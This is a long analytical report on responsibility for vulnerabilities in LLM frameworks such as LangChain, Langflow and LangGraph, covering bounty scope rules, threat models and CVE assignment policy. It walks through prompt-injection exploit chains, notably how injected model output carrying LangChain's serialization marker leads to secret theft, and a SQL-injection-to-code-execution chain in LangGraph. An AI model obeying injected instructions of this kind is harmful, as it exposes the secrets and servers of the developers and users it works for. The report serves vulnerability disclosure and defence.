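More general exclusions cover theoretical problems, denial of service (attacks that make a system unavailable), and reports generated mainly by AI without manual validation and a working demonstration. Two of the ten LangChain flaws that received CVEs through huntr involved denial of service, so they would not qualify today.

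The rule on prompt injection is the most useful of these because it separates how an attack arrives from the fault that lets it succeed. LLMMathChain would have been in scope in 2023, because prompt injection only delivered the attack and the fault was LangChain's own use of exec. The shop's leaked addresses would be out of scope because the framework worked as designed, and the Python tool would probably be out of scope too.

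The rule on configurations is harder to defend when combined with the flags. The requests tools won't start unless a developer sets allow_dangerous_requests to True. Doing so relaxes a secure default, so LangChain can decline any SSRF report that depends on it. The flag shifts responsibility to the developer without making the component safer. On the same page, LangChain also asks for flaws in "the configurations developers commonly use", which could include this one. A researcher can't tell from the text which statement would take precedence.

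LangChain does consider these attacks serious when its own servers are the target. Its separate Intigriti programme for hosted products names SSRF among its priorities, along with abuse of an agent's capabilities to reach data or systems beyond their intended boundaries. This can be consistent with its position on the framework, because LangChain operates the hosted products and so accepts the application developer's share of the responsibility for them.

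As of 4 December 2026, the open-source programme had received 190 submissions and accepted 25, or about 13%. The total includes reports still under review and may include duplicates, so the other 165 were not all mistaken. LangChain says the programme has no bounties, yet the page lists $13,250 in payouts, averaging $631. Some of these payouts may predate a change in the terms. The programme for hosted products had received only 19 submissions and accepted five by early November.

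### Threat models and their reviewers

LangChain advises researchers on Intigriti to check whether a repository contains a THREAT_MODEL.md file. A threat model lists a system's components, the trust boundaries between them and what an attacker might do at each one. LangChain's files are also supposed to record which risks the project has already accepted, so the outcome of a report can be settled before anyone submits it.

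In March 2026, John Kennedy of LangChain proposed a threat model for Deep Agents, a project that includes a library and a command-line program for running agents. *docs: add threat model for deepagents monorepo* (Kennedy, 2026) treated a person's approval of risky actions as the main security control. The draft excluded prompt injection that leads to arbitrary tool execution from its scope. Under the proposal, LangChain's responsibility would end once it had provided the approval step by default.

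A reviewer asked why this was outside the threat model, since prompt injection could interact with many other components depending on the environment. Kennedy replied that LangChain doesn't restrict which models developers use, so it can't guarantee how those models will behave. That is a good reason not to promise that a model will resist an attacker's instructions, but it doesn't fully answer the reviewer, because the framework still determines what can happen after the model follows those instructions.

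A reviewer of the draft's list of protections for shell commands asked whether the mitigation existed only in a server component called ACP, and not in the library or the command-line program. If so, developers using the library would have been responsible for everything beyond a safeguard that the library lacked. The draft also counted a setting that confines an agent to certain file paths as a control, but the reviewer wrote that it "wasn't really done for security purposes".

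In April, Kennedy proposed threat model files for the two main packages in *docs: security add threat models for langchain-core and langchain_v1* (2026). The proposal describes a shell tool that passes model-written commands to bash, a standard command-line program, without validating them. Kennedy called this "by design" and pointed to execution policies, which isolate the commands, as the protection.

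This is defensible, since a shell tool exists to run commands and filtering had already failed for PALChain. Isolation is the better approach, but how well it protects people depends on the default execution policy.

Kennedy also found that one version of the file-search feature follows symbolic links, which are files that point to other files, so it could read files outside the folder the developer had allowed. The fault here looks like LangChain's, because the developer set a limit that the framework might not enforce.

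Yurtsev reviewed the April files and objected to a passage on Jinja2, a template language that can run code. Kennedy had written that developers who opt in to Jinja2 accept the remaining risk of an attacker escaping its sandbox. Yurtsev answered that the sandbox "isn't that sandboxed", that most users don't know this, and that it would be safer to assume Jinja2 is dangerous with untrusted input. This is also a fair criticism of the flags, because developers can't meaningfully accept a risk they don't know about.

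The files also mention a filter in langchain-core that blocks requests to private addresses and cloud metadata services, a protection both components lacked in 2024. Kennedy noted that LangChain doesn't control whether the code making a request uses the filter. Yurtsev wanted the filter out of scope because it was an internal interface.

The Deep Agents proposal was still a draft in March, and the proposal for the main packages was still open in April. It isn't clear whether LangChain later merged either. CodSpeed's *docs(security): add threat model and README security guidance* records that LangChain did merge a threat model for a smaller project, quickjs-rs. By December, the Intigriti page mentioned threat model files in "some repositories" but didn't say which.

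Other projects define their scope differently. OpenClaw, an AI agent platform that connects to services such as WhatsApp and Slack, includes tool calls and MCP servers in its threat model and adds that "nothing is explicitly out of scope". OpenClaw is closer to a finished product than LangChain, so its maintainers make more of the decisions that LangChain leaves to developers. A threat model is also easier to widen than a bounty programme, because listing a danger doesn't commit anyone to accept a report about it.

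The threat model in the documentation for Apache Magpie (2026), an Apache Software Foundation project, tags each claim with its source, such as the project's documentation, a maintainer's statement on the record or an assumption that nobody has confirmed. Kennedy generated the April files with AI agents and then checked the findings against the source code. Tags like Magpie's would have helped LangChain's reviewers, and with them a researcher could tell which limits on responsibility the maintainers had actually agreed to.

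### Should maintainers judge their own products?

Maintainers have good reasons to want written rules. *A Deep Dive Into How Open-Source Project Maintainers Review and Resolve Bug...* (Ayala, Ngo and Garcia, 2025) studied maintainers who had dealt with bounty reports, mostly through huntr. In the study, 51 maintainers listed the benefits and difficulties, 90 rated their importance, and 17 were interviewed. The most serious difficulties were bounty hunters who cared mainly about money or CVEs, and pressure to review their reports. A published scope should help with both, since a maintainer can point to a rule instead of arguing each case. However, the study covered open-source projects in general, many of which have little funding or security experience. LangChain is a company with paid staff, so it has less justification for turning reports away.

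AI has made the problem worse. The Apache Software Foundation's *huntr.com discontinued* announced that the foundation's projects would no longer accept reports through huntr because "the volume exploded and the quality imploded". Most reports the foundation received involved an LLM, but those from huntr seemed especially careless. The foundation told researchers to compare their findings with each project's published security model before reporting them through the official channel. LangChain refused all AI-generated reports in February 2026, but its later Intigriti rules allow them if a person has validated the finding and can demonstrate it. The later rules are better because they require proof of the finding, regardless of how someone arrived at it.

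Written rules also save researchers time. Before testing the shell tool, they can learn that LangChain doesn't regard missing validation as a flaw. The rules also help application developers who read them, because the exclusions show which risks LangChain expects developers to handle.

The objection is that LangChain has an interest in what counts as a flaw. It wrote the exclusions, decides which reports meet them and, under the February policy, makes the final decision on severity. Severity under the policy depends on realistic impact in common deployments, whereas CVSS, the standard system for scoring vulnerabilities, rates a library by its worst-case usage, as Kennedy explained in the Deep Agents discussion. Both methods are reasonable for their purposes, but LangChain's will tend to produce lower ratings, and a flaw it rates as medium earns the reporter nothing.

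LangChain has a stake in what counts as a flaw, but an independent reviewer would probably accept most of its exclusions. Nobody could sensibly ask a maintainer to repair a private application or guarantee the behaviour of every model. The exclusions that LangChain can trigger by its own actions deserve more suspicion. Deprecating a function, moving code to an experimental package or putting a component behind a flag can each take a flaw out of scope while applications remain exposed to it.

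Publishing the outcomes would make such decisions easier to check. huntr showed each report's title and verdict, which lets readers compare the two SSRF cases. LangChain's Intigriti page shows only totals and a log of recent activity. Participating researchers must also agree not to discuss vulnerability information without written consent, with no exception for reports LangChain has rejected.

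## How CVE rules decide whose flaw it is, 2024 to 2026

LangChain can close a report under its own scope rules, but those rules don't bind other organisations, so a researcher can take the rejected report to one of them and ask for a CVE. The CVE Program's *CNA Operational Rules* govern these requests. Three versions have taken effect since 2024, most recently version 4.2.0 on 25 August 2026.

### Who can assign a CVE to a framework

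The program had 502 CNAs at the end of March 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Companies to Play Bigger Role in CVE Program, Says CISA* (2026). Several kinds of CNA could assign a CVE to an LLM framework:

- The supplier, which is the program's term for whoever makes a product. A maintainer that becomes a CNA can assign CVEs to its own framework.
- GitHub, which assigns CVEs when maintainers request them through a draft advisory.
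- A bounty platform, such as huntr, which issued the CVE for LangChain's RequestsToolkit.
- A research CNA, often a security company, which covers flaws that it discovers or coordinates in products outside other CNAs' scope.
- A CNA of last resort, which handles flaws that would otherwise go without a CVE. MITRE runs one.

The CNA with the most appropriate scope, usually the supplier's, has a "right of first refusal". If it refuses and the flaw is already public, a Root (an organisation that oversees a group of CNAs) must decide whether a vulnerability exists. If the Root finds one, it has to get another CNA to assign the CVE within 72 hours of learning about the refusal. Silence for 72 hours counts as a refusal. Announcing in advance that certain flaws won't get CVEs also counts, so a supplier can't settle the matter by publishing a list of exclusions.

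A researcher with an unpublished flaw is in a weaker position. Under version 4.1.0 of the rules, every refusal led to the program's dispute process. Version 4.2.0 still requires a dispute if the supplier's CNA denies that a vulnerability exists. But if that CNA accepts the vulnerability and declines to assign it a CVE ID, the researcher can go straight to a CNA of last resort.

A maintainer who isn't a CNA has no right of first refusal over CVE assignments. MITRE prefers these maintainers to request their own CVEs, but accepts a request from the person who found the flaw if the maintainer is unwilling or can't be reached. It then checks for reasonable evidence "to the extent practical". The rules recommend notifying the maintainer, but let CNAs of last resort skip the notification to save effort. MITRE usually assigns CVEs when the maintainer has no CNA, so LangChain probably had none when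 MITRE published the GmailToolkit record in July 2025. MITRE also prefers covering many flaws to adding detail about each one, which may be why that record's product fields contain "n/a".

Since version 4.2.0, a CNA waives its right of first refusal unless it offers a way to request CVEs without terms that restrict assigning and publishing them. A supplier CNA would probably lose that right if its only channel had a confidentiality rule like the one in LangChain's Intigriti programme.

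The 72-hour clock is meant to start only after someone has determined that a vulnerability exists, according to January 2026 minutes of the CVE Board (2026), which approves the rules. On that reading, a supplier can spend weeks considering a report without missing the deadline. The minutes also record that ambiguous language causes misunderstandings, but version 4.2.0 of the rules kept the same wording.

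### When is a default setting a vulnerability?

Frameworks often come with dangerous features switched on, so the rules on insecure defaults matter a lot in deciding whose flaw it is. The CVE Program covered these defaults in one sentence in version 4.0 of its rules, in force from August 2024: "Insecure default configuration settings SHOULD be determined to be Vulnerabilities." In the rules, "SHOULD" marks a recommendation and "MUST" a requirement. Another rule recommended against CVEs for well-documented changes that users make to the defaults. The CVE Program repeated both rules word for word in version 4.1.0, in May 2025.

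Members of the program's Strategic Planning Working Group thought the sentence was hard to apply, because people disagree about what "insecure" means and their views change over time. Another concern was that suppliers would make worse design choices just to avoid a CVE. The group kept returning to an "element of surprise". A default is probably a vulnerability if its effect on security would surprise users, but probably isn't if it is widely known, clearly documented and consistent over time.

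The rules in version 4.2.0 use this idea but leave more room for CVEs than an early draft did:

- **4.1.1:** If a supplier determines that its product has a vulnerability, other CNAs should agree.
- **4.1.3:** CNAs should treat insecure defaults as vulnerabilities, though this may require judgement and lead to disputes.
- **4.1.3.1:** CNAs must make a reasonable effort to understand the default. They should consider the documentation, general knowledge and common uses.
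- **4.1.3.2:** They should treat a default as a vulnerability if its security behaviour is undocumented, poorly documented, surprising or unexpected.
- **4.1.3.3:** They should do the same if a default enables direct exploitation.
- **4.1.3.4:** They may decide that a consistently well-documented and widely known default is not a vulnerability.
- **4.1.3.5:** They should not treat a change from the default as a vulnerability if an authorised user made it and it is well documented or commonly understood.
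- **4.1.3.6:** If a supplier calls its own insecure default a vulnerability, or changes a default to address one, other CNAs should agree.

The early draft suggested that CNAs *should not* treat well-documented, widely known defaults as vulnerabilities, but the final rule says only that they *may* decline to. A CNA can therefore still assign a CVE even if the supplier points to its documentation.

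PyYAML's load function would be a difficult case under these rules. Its documentation carried a warning, so a CNA could decline to assign a CVE under 4.1.3.4. But an attacker could run commands through load just by supplying a file, which makes it a vulnerability under 4.1.3.3. The rules don't rank the two, although 4.1.3.3, as a recommendation, presumably carries more weight than 4.1.3.4, which only gives permission. A function's normal behaviour also may not count as a "configuration setting". If it doesn't, the CNA has to rely on the program's general definition of a vulnerability, which includes conditions that allow someone to violate "an explicit or implicit security policy".

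Rule 4.1.3.6 could discourage maintainers from improving their defaults, since others may take the change as an admission of fault. The Commons Collections maintainers disabled an unsafe feature while denying that their library was at fault. They could still take that position under the new rule, because it applies only when a change addresses a vulnerability, and a maintainer can describe the change as extra protection.

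Under rule 4.1.1, other CNAs should accept a supplier's admission that its product has a vulnerability, but no rule recommends that they accept a denial. If a CNA can't decide after a reasonable effort, it should assign the CVE. The CVE Board can't apply the new rules retroactively, so they don't affect the LangChain CVEs of 2023 to 2025.

### Dependencies, shared code and protocols

A product that includes a framework's vulnerable code shares the framework's CVE. An application developer who installs a repaired version of LangChain doesn't need a new CVE, and any advisory for the application should cite the framework's. If the developer's company and the framework's maintainer are both CNAs, and the company finds a flaw in the framework, it must notify the maintainer and let them assign the CVE first.

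The rules also discourage duplicates like the several entries for PALChain. A CNA that can't tell whether two problems can be fixed independently should assign a single CVE.

Rule 4.2.14 is the closest the program comes to choosing between maintainers and application developers. It covers a product that is vulnerable because it uses the functionality or specification of another product. The CNA has to ask whether there is a secure way to use it:

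- If there is, each product known to use it insecurely must get its own CVE.
- If there isn't, the CNA must assign one CVE for all of them.
- If the CNA is unsure, it should assign separate CVEs to the products.

When it is uncertain whose flaw it is, CVE records will name the products built on a framework or protocol. This applies to the CVEs issued after the 2026 disclosure about MCP, because version 4.1.0 of the CVE rules left this rule unchanged.

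The rules don't define a "secure way". LangChain's requests tools can be safe if a developer puts them behind a proxy that blocks private addresses. One CNA might accept that as a secure way, while another might object that the framework doesn't offer one itself. The second view is more reasonable if most developers would have to build the protection themselves, but nothing in the rules supports it over the first.

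Under version 4.2.0, CNAs should not treat a way around an "inherently imperfect" detection or protection technique as a vulnerability, unless the technique is fundamentally ineffective or its implementation has a specific flaw. Getting past a prompt injection filter by rewording an instruction would rarely qualify. A bypass of the PALChain filter might, because blocking certain Python names was never likely to stop a determined attacker.

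Old code stays covered by the CVE system after its maintainers abandon it. CNAs should still assign CVEs to products that no longer receive fixes, and must tag any record that covers only such products. LangChain excludes archived repositories from its bounty programme, but a flaw in langchain-experimental can still get a CVE, though finding someone to assign it may take longer. Daniel Larson of CISA told a July 2026 CVE Program forum that AI tools were finding flaws in dependencies and abandoned projects where it was unclear who should assign the CVE (CVE Program, 2026).

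### The rules applied to three hypothetical components

Suppose a framework includes a helper that answers questions about spreadsheets and, by default, runs any Python the model writes. The documentation doesn't mention this. A CNA should treat the behaviour as a vulnerability because it is undocumented and surprising. If someone can reach the helper by typing a question, the default also enables direct exploitation. The CVE should name the framework, and the maintainer would have little chance of winning a dispute.

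LangChain's CSV agent is harder to classify because its documentation included a warning. But the exception in rule 4.1.3.4 also requires the default to be widely known, and this one probably wasn't.

Suppose the framework has a tool for running shell commands that stays off until the developer sets a flag. The documentation warns that anyone who can influence the prompt may then be able to run commands on the server, and tells developers to use a container. Setting the flag is a well-documented change by an authorised user, so the framework should not get a CVE. If a company sets the flag without using a container in a product it sells to the public, the CVE belongs to that product.

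This reasoning supports the databases that list LangChain's flag as the fix for RequestsToolkit. The flag made the component no safer, but it turned a default into a choice, which matters under the CVE rules. Developers have to know what they are choosing, though, so Yurtsev's objection about the Jinja2 sandbox also applies here. If a flag's documentation exaggerates the protection, the flag is not well documented, and a CNA could reasonably blame the framework.

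The last component is a database function with a fixed query and separate slots for values, so that the database treats the values only as data. An application developer ignores the slots and pastes each customer's message into the query. Because the function can be used securely, the flaw is in the application. The application should get a CVE if it is publicly available, but not if it is an in-house system.

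LangChain says the GmailToolkit flaw is of this kind. The CVE rules can't settle that, because someone has to reproduce the attack to find where the unsafe step occurs.

### Guidance and pilots for AI products

CNAs must not accept or refuse a CVE solely because a product uses AI, but the general rules give little guidance on prompt injection. In October 2025 the program's AI Working Group presented a draft playbook to the CVE Board (2025) for organisations that release AI products, meant to clarify when flaws such as prompt injection and unsafe deserialization of models should get CVEs. The group emphasised that most problems arise in the applications of AI models, not in the models. This distinction doesn't help much in deciding whose flaw it is with LangChain, because the framework and the products built on it are both on the application side.

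The Board hadn't decided whether the playbook should be a white paper or a blog post, and it isn't clear whether the program ever published it. Version 4.2.0 of the rules, approved ten months later, doesn't include the playbook in its list of other useful guidance.

AI companies have been joining the CVE program as CNAs. OpenAI (2025) published a policy in November 2025 for assigning CVEs to its own products. Callahan (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s CNA Designation Marks the Industrialization of Vulnerability Discovery* that Anthropic became a CNA on 28 July 2026. Larger technology companies that also develop AI, including Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA, were already CNAs.

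OpenAI generally assigns CVEs to flaws in software it distributes, but not to problems on its own servers. It also excludes jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safety rules), "misconfigurations" and fixes that only add another layer of defence. Excluding misconfigurations is consistent with the CVE rules if the term means mistakes by users, but would conflict with them if OpenAI also applied the term to its own insecure defaults.

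OpenAI has at least been willing to name its own products in CVE records. In June 2026 it published *CVE-2026-11326* (2026), which covers its Atlas browser. Atlas gave web pages on OpenAI's domain access to privileged browser functions, and an attacker could exploit a flaw in OpenAI's forum to reach those functions. The fix limited that access to fewer sites.

The CVE Program's *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot* sets conditions for leading AI companies that want to assign CVEs to flaws they find in other people's software. The pilot runs for six months before a formal review. Participants must have a person validate each finding, and they may not assign a CVE to a flaw in a product whose supplier is a CNA. They must tell any other supplier that it can choose a CNA itself, and after 72 hours they may assign the CVE if nobody else has.

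One of the conditions gives maintainers a useful defence. The program tells participants not to assign a CVE when an installation that exposes the vulnerable code to untrusted input is technically possible but is unsupported or has no real security relevance. A framework maintainer could declare that it doesn't support running a shell tool on a public server without a container, and then argue that reports about such servers shouldn't get CVEs.

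The condition makes sense because participants at the July forum complained about reports that ignored a product's trust or threat model, and an AI system can produce these in large numbers. But it is fair only if "unsupported" reflects how people really use the product. A maintainer shouldn't be able to publish tutorials for a risky setup and then call it unsupported when someone attacks it. The program helps a little by suggesting that researchers ask an AI model whether the real problem is that a feature "should not have been exposed in the default configuration".

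The program is running another pilot for companies that build on other people's code. The CVE Board (2025) discussed letting suppliers such as Microsoft add their own status to CVE records for components such as curl, a data transfer tool. The CVE Program's *CVE Announce* (2026) reported that the pilot was under way by May 2026 and noted that a flaw in a component may not affect every product that includes it.

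A company that sells a product built on LangChain could use this to tell customers that the GmailToolkit record doesn't apply to its product because the product never connects to a mailbox. That would spare customers some unnecessary work. The record would still name the same product, though, and only suppliers that are CNAs can use this option, so most teams with in-house applications will still have to work out for themselves whether the record applies to them.

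### Can a researcher overrule a supplier?

The CVE Program (2022) set out how disputes work in its first dispute policy, which it has since updated. The person who disagrees sends their reasons to the responsible CNA, which has three business days to acknowledge them and normally five more to decide. If the person rejects the decision, they can appeal to a Root, then to a top-level Root such as MITRE, and finally to the Council of Roots, which chooses whether to hear the case. Each level follows the same procedure.

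In practice this can take much longer. In *a CVE dispute*, a member of the curl project describes the project's first dispute since it became a CNA. curl had a bug in how it checked certificates for hostnames that begin with a dot. Such names don't work in DNS, so an attack would require an unlikely combination of conditions. The project fixed the bug on 8 December 2025 but refused to assign it a CVE.

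The reporter's dispute reached curl on 10 February 2026. MITRE asked the project for its reasons in February, May and June. Each time, curl sent nearly the same answer and a link to the same public discussion. MITRE agreed with curl on 24 June.

A researcher got the opposite result in a case the CVE Board discussed in January 2026. A supplier's CNA had decided that the researcher's report didn't describe a vulnerability. Another CNA disputed this on the researcher's behalf, MITRE put the two in contact, and the second CNA eventually published the record. Alec Summers of MITRE told CyberScoop that a CNA can't easily hide a flaw, because an outside researcher can escalate the disagreement.

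The curl project makes a good argument for giving suppliers the first say. It estimates that its library has about thirty billion installations, so every CVE creates work for many security teams. An outsider who wants credit for a discovery has little reason to consider that work. Suppliers also usually know their own code best. Becoming a CNA let curl stop what its maintainers considered "bogus CVEs". That is a reasonable aim for a project that has published 57 vulnerabilities in its own software.

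The arrangement works less well for LLM frameworks. In the curl case, everyone could examine the function and agree on what it did. In a dispute with LangChain, people usually agree on what the code does but disagree about what developers should have expected. Much of the evidence about those expectations comes from documentation and threat models that the maintainer wrote. The rules recommend that CNAs also consider common uses, which deserve at least as much weight as the maintainer's documents.

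A supplier can refuse a CVE request with a few emails, but application developers may then go months without a warning. Once a supplier's CNA has refused, MITRE puts the request in the same queue as all the others. Publishing the flaw is the researcher's best way to get a decision, because a Root then has to make one, but publishing also alerts attackers. The supplier should still decide first, but this is fair to everyone else only if the CVE program enforces its deadlines.

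### What a "disputed" record tells a user

A dispute can also begin after publication, in which case the program may add a "disputed" tag and an explanation to the record. MITRE reports that these disputes are more common than those before publication. Some records have the tag from the start because the original report shows a bug, but people disagree about whether it is a vulnerability. A patch doesn't settle the question, since maintainers also fix ordinary bugs.

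Few CVE records carry the disputed tag. In runZero's *All American CVE Rejects* (2026), Tod Beardsley, a member of the CVE Board, counted about 40,000 records with a 2025 number. Of these, 120 were still disputed in January 2026, and the program had withdrawn another 18 after a dispute. Among records numbered 2024, 105 were still disputed and 82 had been withdrawn. Beardsley suggests that most CVEs may be sound, or that disputing one may be too much trouble for most people. The curl case makes the second explanation believable.

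A CVE record tagged "disputed" stays published, and the tag doesn't mean that the supplier has won the dispute. The tag can be temporary or indefinite, according to the CVE Program's *CVE Records States and Tags*. When the CVE Board discussed permanently disputed records in October 2025, some participants wanted a group with several perspectives to make final decisions, while others preferred to show users both sides and let them judge the risk in their own systems.

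When members of the CVE Program display data from a disputed CVE record, they must also display its disputed status and the explanation. GitHub is a member, but its advisory about GmailToolkit omits LangChain's objection, at least in GCVE's copy.

Beardsley advises users to read a disputed record's references and to ask the CNA or the original reporter about the disagreement. Developers who use GmailToolkit should also check whether their own application passes text from incoming email to code that can run commands. If it does, the application needs fixing whichever side is right about the CVE.

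## Flaws found in framework code, 2025 and 2026

Several research teams have counted the published flaws in LLM software. Their counts show that most of the mistakes in published code are old types, but not whether maintainers or application developers are more often at fault, because hardly any public records cover private applications. Assigning responsibility requires following an attack through the code, and three flaws from 2025 and 2026 have enough published detail for that.

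### What the counts can show

For *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild*, Shifat, Baburaj and colleagues (2026) searched GitHub's advisory database for entries from January 2025 to January 2026 that mentioned terms such as "langchain", "mcp" or "embeddings". They found 295 advisories about 133 packages. Some of the packages had little to do with LLMs, so the researchers read every package's documentation. They judged that 84 packages would serve no purpose without an LLM, and these account for 226 of the advisories.

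The team sorted the advisories by CWE (Common Weakness Enumeration), a standard catalogue of coding mistakes. Code injection was the most common, with 24 cases, followed by command injection and unsafe deserialization with 22 each. The team found no new kind of coding mistake, but sorting by a catalogue that largely predates LLMs was unlikely to reveal one. About a fifth of the advisories had no fix when the team collected the data, so developers using those packages had no patched version to upgrade to.

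Two of the researchers then read 100 of the advisories and labelled them using a list of ten risks for LLM applications from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance. An advisory could have several labels. The most common were supply chain (44 advisories), excessive agency (20), which means giving a model more power than it should have, and prompt injection (18). Seven advisories combined prompt injection with excessive agency and careless handling of the model's output, much like the shop's leak.

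The supply chain and excessive agency figures can't be read as the maintainers' and developers' respective shares of the blame. GitHub's advisories are about published packages, so almost any of them could count as a supply chain problem for somebody. A model can also have too much power because the framework granted it by default. The database leaves out reports that maintainers rejected, which are the most disputed.

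Advisories also have no field for whether a model played a part in the attack. They record the package, affected versions, severity and CWE category, so Shifat and colleagues had to work out the model's role from the descriptions. GitHub correctly classifies one of their examples, a flaw in the package spacy-llm, as code injection, but that label doesn't show that the attack goes through a prompt template. A team whose agent reads strangers' emails would want to fix such flaws first but has no reliable way to search for them.

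Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, examined 529 vulnerabilities in more than 70 projects across the LLM supply chain. They classed 81.5% as traditional software flaws and 18.5% as specific to LLMs. Only 41 of the CVEs were in agent frameworks, so most of the sample comes from other kinds of software. The split doesn't help much in deciding who is at fault, since SQL injection is a traditional flaw whether a maintainer or an application developer wrote the unsafe query.

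The largest study, *AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs* (Maugeri, 2025), used a group of AI agents to classify about 128,000 CVEs from 2021 to 2025. About 1.57%, or roughly 2,000, were relevant to AI. Two-thirds of those were traditional flaws in AI-related software, and the rest involved attacks on AI models. An attack that uses prompt injection to reach a framework's exec call could reasonably go in either group.

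Totals like these also depend heavily on definitions. In *Fault Lines in the AI Ecosystem*, a report from the security company Trend Micro, Girnus, Ciancaglini and colleagues counted 2,130 AI-related CVEs in 2025 alone, more than Maugeri found in the whole period. The two teams probably define "AI-related" differently.

One dataset does include applications. Ma, Quan and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Supply Chain and Risks of Large Language Model Applications*, collected 3,859 LLM applications from Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, along with the libraries they use. They found 1,229 vulnerabilities in the libraries and only 50 problems in the applications. The gap mostly reflects differences in record-keeping, because they could look up library flaws in OSV's database but had to search user discussions for application problems, which no such database covers. They also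 found that some applications depended on more than 20 libraries, many with critical CVEs, so a developer can inherit many flaws from libraries.

### LangChain's serialization flaw

LangChain saves objects, such as chat messages, by turning each one into a dictionary (a set of named fields) with a field called "lc" that marks it as a LangChain object. When LangChain loads saved data, it rebuilds an object from any dictionary with that marker and treats other dictionaries as plain data. This is unsafe if outsiders can add the marker, which the functions that save data, dumps() and dumpd(), allowed until December 2025.

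LangChain's advisory on CVE-2025-68664, GitHub's *GHSA-C67J-W6G6-Q2CM* (2025), identifies prompt injection as the most common route. An attack could go like this:

1. The attacker gets the model to include a dictionary with the marker in its reply, in a field meant for extra information about the reply.
2. LangChain saves the reply in the course of ordinary work, for example while streaming events to the application.
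3. LangChain loads the saved data, finds the marker and mistakes the attacker's dictionary for one of its own objects.
4. While rebuilding the object, LangChain reads a secret from the server's environment variables, where applications often keep passwords and keys.

The attacker could also have LangChain create other objects, though only from an approved list of packages. Yarden Porat, who discovered the flaw, examined that list for the security company Cyata. According to Cyata (2025), one approved class sends a web request as soon as LangChain creates an instance of it. An attacker could choose the address and put a secret in the request, stealing the secret without seeing the model's replies. Porat suspected that an attacker could also run code, but found a way to do so only if the application later used a Jinja2 template from the attacker.

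LangChain lists 12 ways an application could be exposed. Some involve a developer loading data from an untrusted source, which is close to the Java mistake of 2015. In others, LangChain called the unsafe functions internally when a developer used its message history or the older version of its event streaming, so the developer didn't have to call them.

LangChain is responsible for this flaw, even though prompt injection delivered the attack. Microsoft (2026) described the flaw as a failure to separate data from control signals. Prompt injection exploits a similar failure inside the model, which nobody knows how to fix. Ordinary code can prevent it by escaping reserved words, which means altering them so that the program reads them as plain data, but LangChain had left this step out. The attack didn't need a model, because a user who could put the marker into saved metadata some other way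 would have achieved the same thing.

Application developers had little chance of noticing the gap, and it would be unreasonable to expect them to find it first. Porat wrote that it had gone unnoticed for two and a half years in one of the most closely examined AI frameworks, partly because missing code is harder to spot than bad code. Developers could have limited the damage by keeping fewer secrets on the server, but they hadn't misused anything.

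LangChain didn't dispute any of this. Porat reported the flaw on 4 December 2025, the maintainers replied the next day, and they published the advisory on 23 December with fixes in versions 0.3.81 and 1.2.5. According to Cyata, they also paid a $4,000 bounty, while no earlier LangChain bounty on huntr had exceeded $125. The report would still qualify under LangChain's current scope rules, which accept reports of prompt injection when it exploits a vulnerability in the framework's code.

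The repair was also better than the flags LangChain had added in 2024. LangChain escaped the marker, stopped reading secrets from environment variables by default, limited which objects it would rebuild, and blocked Jinja2 templates unless the developer allowed them. Applications that only load standard LangChain objects need no changes, so upgrading makes most applications safer while leaving the feature usable, as PyYAML's safer default did.

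### Langflow's missing login

Langflow's maintainers call it a "code execution platform" in *Security*, a page of its documentation. Developers can use its editor to run any Python code with full access to the server's files and network. Langflow doesn't isolate users who share a server from one another. Whoever runs the server is responsible for isolating them and for the safety of any workflow that runs code written by a model.

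Under these terms, a logged-in user's ability to run Python is a feature. If a company lets two customers share one Langflow process and one reads the other's files, the company can't blame Langflow's maintainers, because they have told it to keep customers separate.

The CVE Program's *CVE-2025-3248* (2025) describes a flaw in every version of Langflow before 1.3.0 that let an attacker run code on the server without logging in. Langflow validated code submitted in a web request by passing it to exec, the same Python function behind several of the LangChain flaws of 2023. Turning on Langflow's own login didn't help, because the part of the server that validated code didn't require it.

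Naveen Sunkavally of the security company Horizon3.ai found the flaw. VulnCheck, a security company and CNA, published the record, according to the CVE Program. It classified the flaw as "Missing Authentication for Critical Function", which is correct because Langflow is entitled to offer code execution, but should not have offered it to everyone who could reach the server. The repaired version still runs Python, but only for people who have logged in.

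CISA lists this flaw in its catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities and describes exploitation as active. It also judged that attackers could automate the attack and gain total control of the software. The attack requires no password and does not depend on how the model responds.

Langflow has a possible defence, because it tells companies that offer Langflow to third parties to enforce authentication outside its container and recommends a secure gateway for other public services. Requiring a login at a gateway would have kept strangers away from the faulty code. The documentation is undated, so it isn't clear whether Langflow gave this advice before the CVE.

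Even if it did, the defence is weak. Langflow provides a login, and an operator who turns it on can fairly expect it to protect the most dangerous part of the product. A gateway is a sensible second barrier, and an operator who relied only on Langflow's login could have been more cautious, but was not reckless. The case would be different for an operator who had switched the login off and put the server on the public internet.

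### LangGraph's checkpoints

LangGraph, LangChain's framework for stateful agents, has a component called a checkpointer that saves an agent's state to a database after each step so that the agent can continue later. Porat (2026) combined two flaws in this system to run commands on a server, and published the work, *From SQLi to RCE*, with the security company Check Point. Check Point warns that an attacker who takes over a LangGraph server can reach everything the agent uses, including customer data, conversation history and login details for other systems.

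One flaw was in LangGraph's function for searching an agent's past states. An application can filter these states by a field name, such as "user_id", and a value, such as "alice". When the states were stored in SQLite, a small database that runs inside an application, LangGraph passed the value to the database safely but inserted the field name directly into the query. LangChain's advisory on the flaw, *GHSA-9rwj-6rc7-p77c* (GitHub, 2025), confirms that anyone who controlled the field name could run their own SQL.

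The other flaw was in how LangGraph loaded saved states. It stored them in msgpack, a compact data format, with an extension for rebuilding Python objects. The stored data could include the name of any Python function, and LangGraph would call that function when it loaded the data. PyYAML had the same flaw almost 20 years earlier.

Porat used the SQL injection to add a fake row to the search results. LangGraph treated the row as a saved state, loaded it and ran the attacker's command. A related injection flaw affected the version for Redis, another database. LangChain's hosted service uses PostgreSQL and was not vulnerable.

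Both mistakes are in LangGraph's code, but the attack also depended on the application. It worked only if the developer had given outsiders access to the history search and let them choose any field name, rather than limiting them to a short list.

In the SQL advisory, LangChain's maintainers argued that users who can choose field names "likely already have legitimate access" to the database, so the flaw might not give them any new powers. This isn't convincing, because a company might let customers search their own conversations without wanting them to run any query they like. The maintainers largely conceded this when they added that an attacker could bypass filters that keep users' data apart. They also scored the flaw as if the attacker needed local access to the machine, although the vulnerable example in the advisory is a web service.

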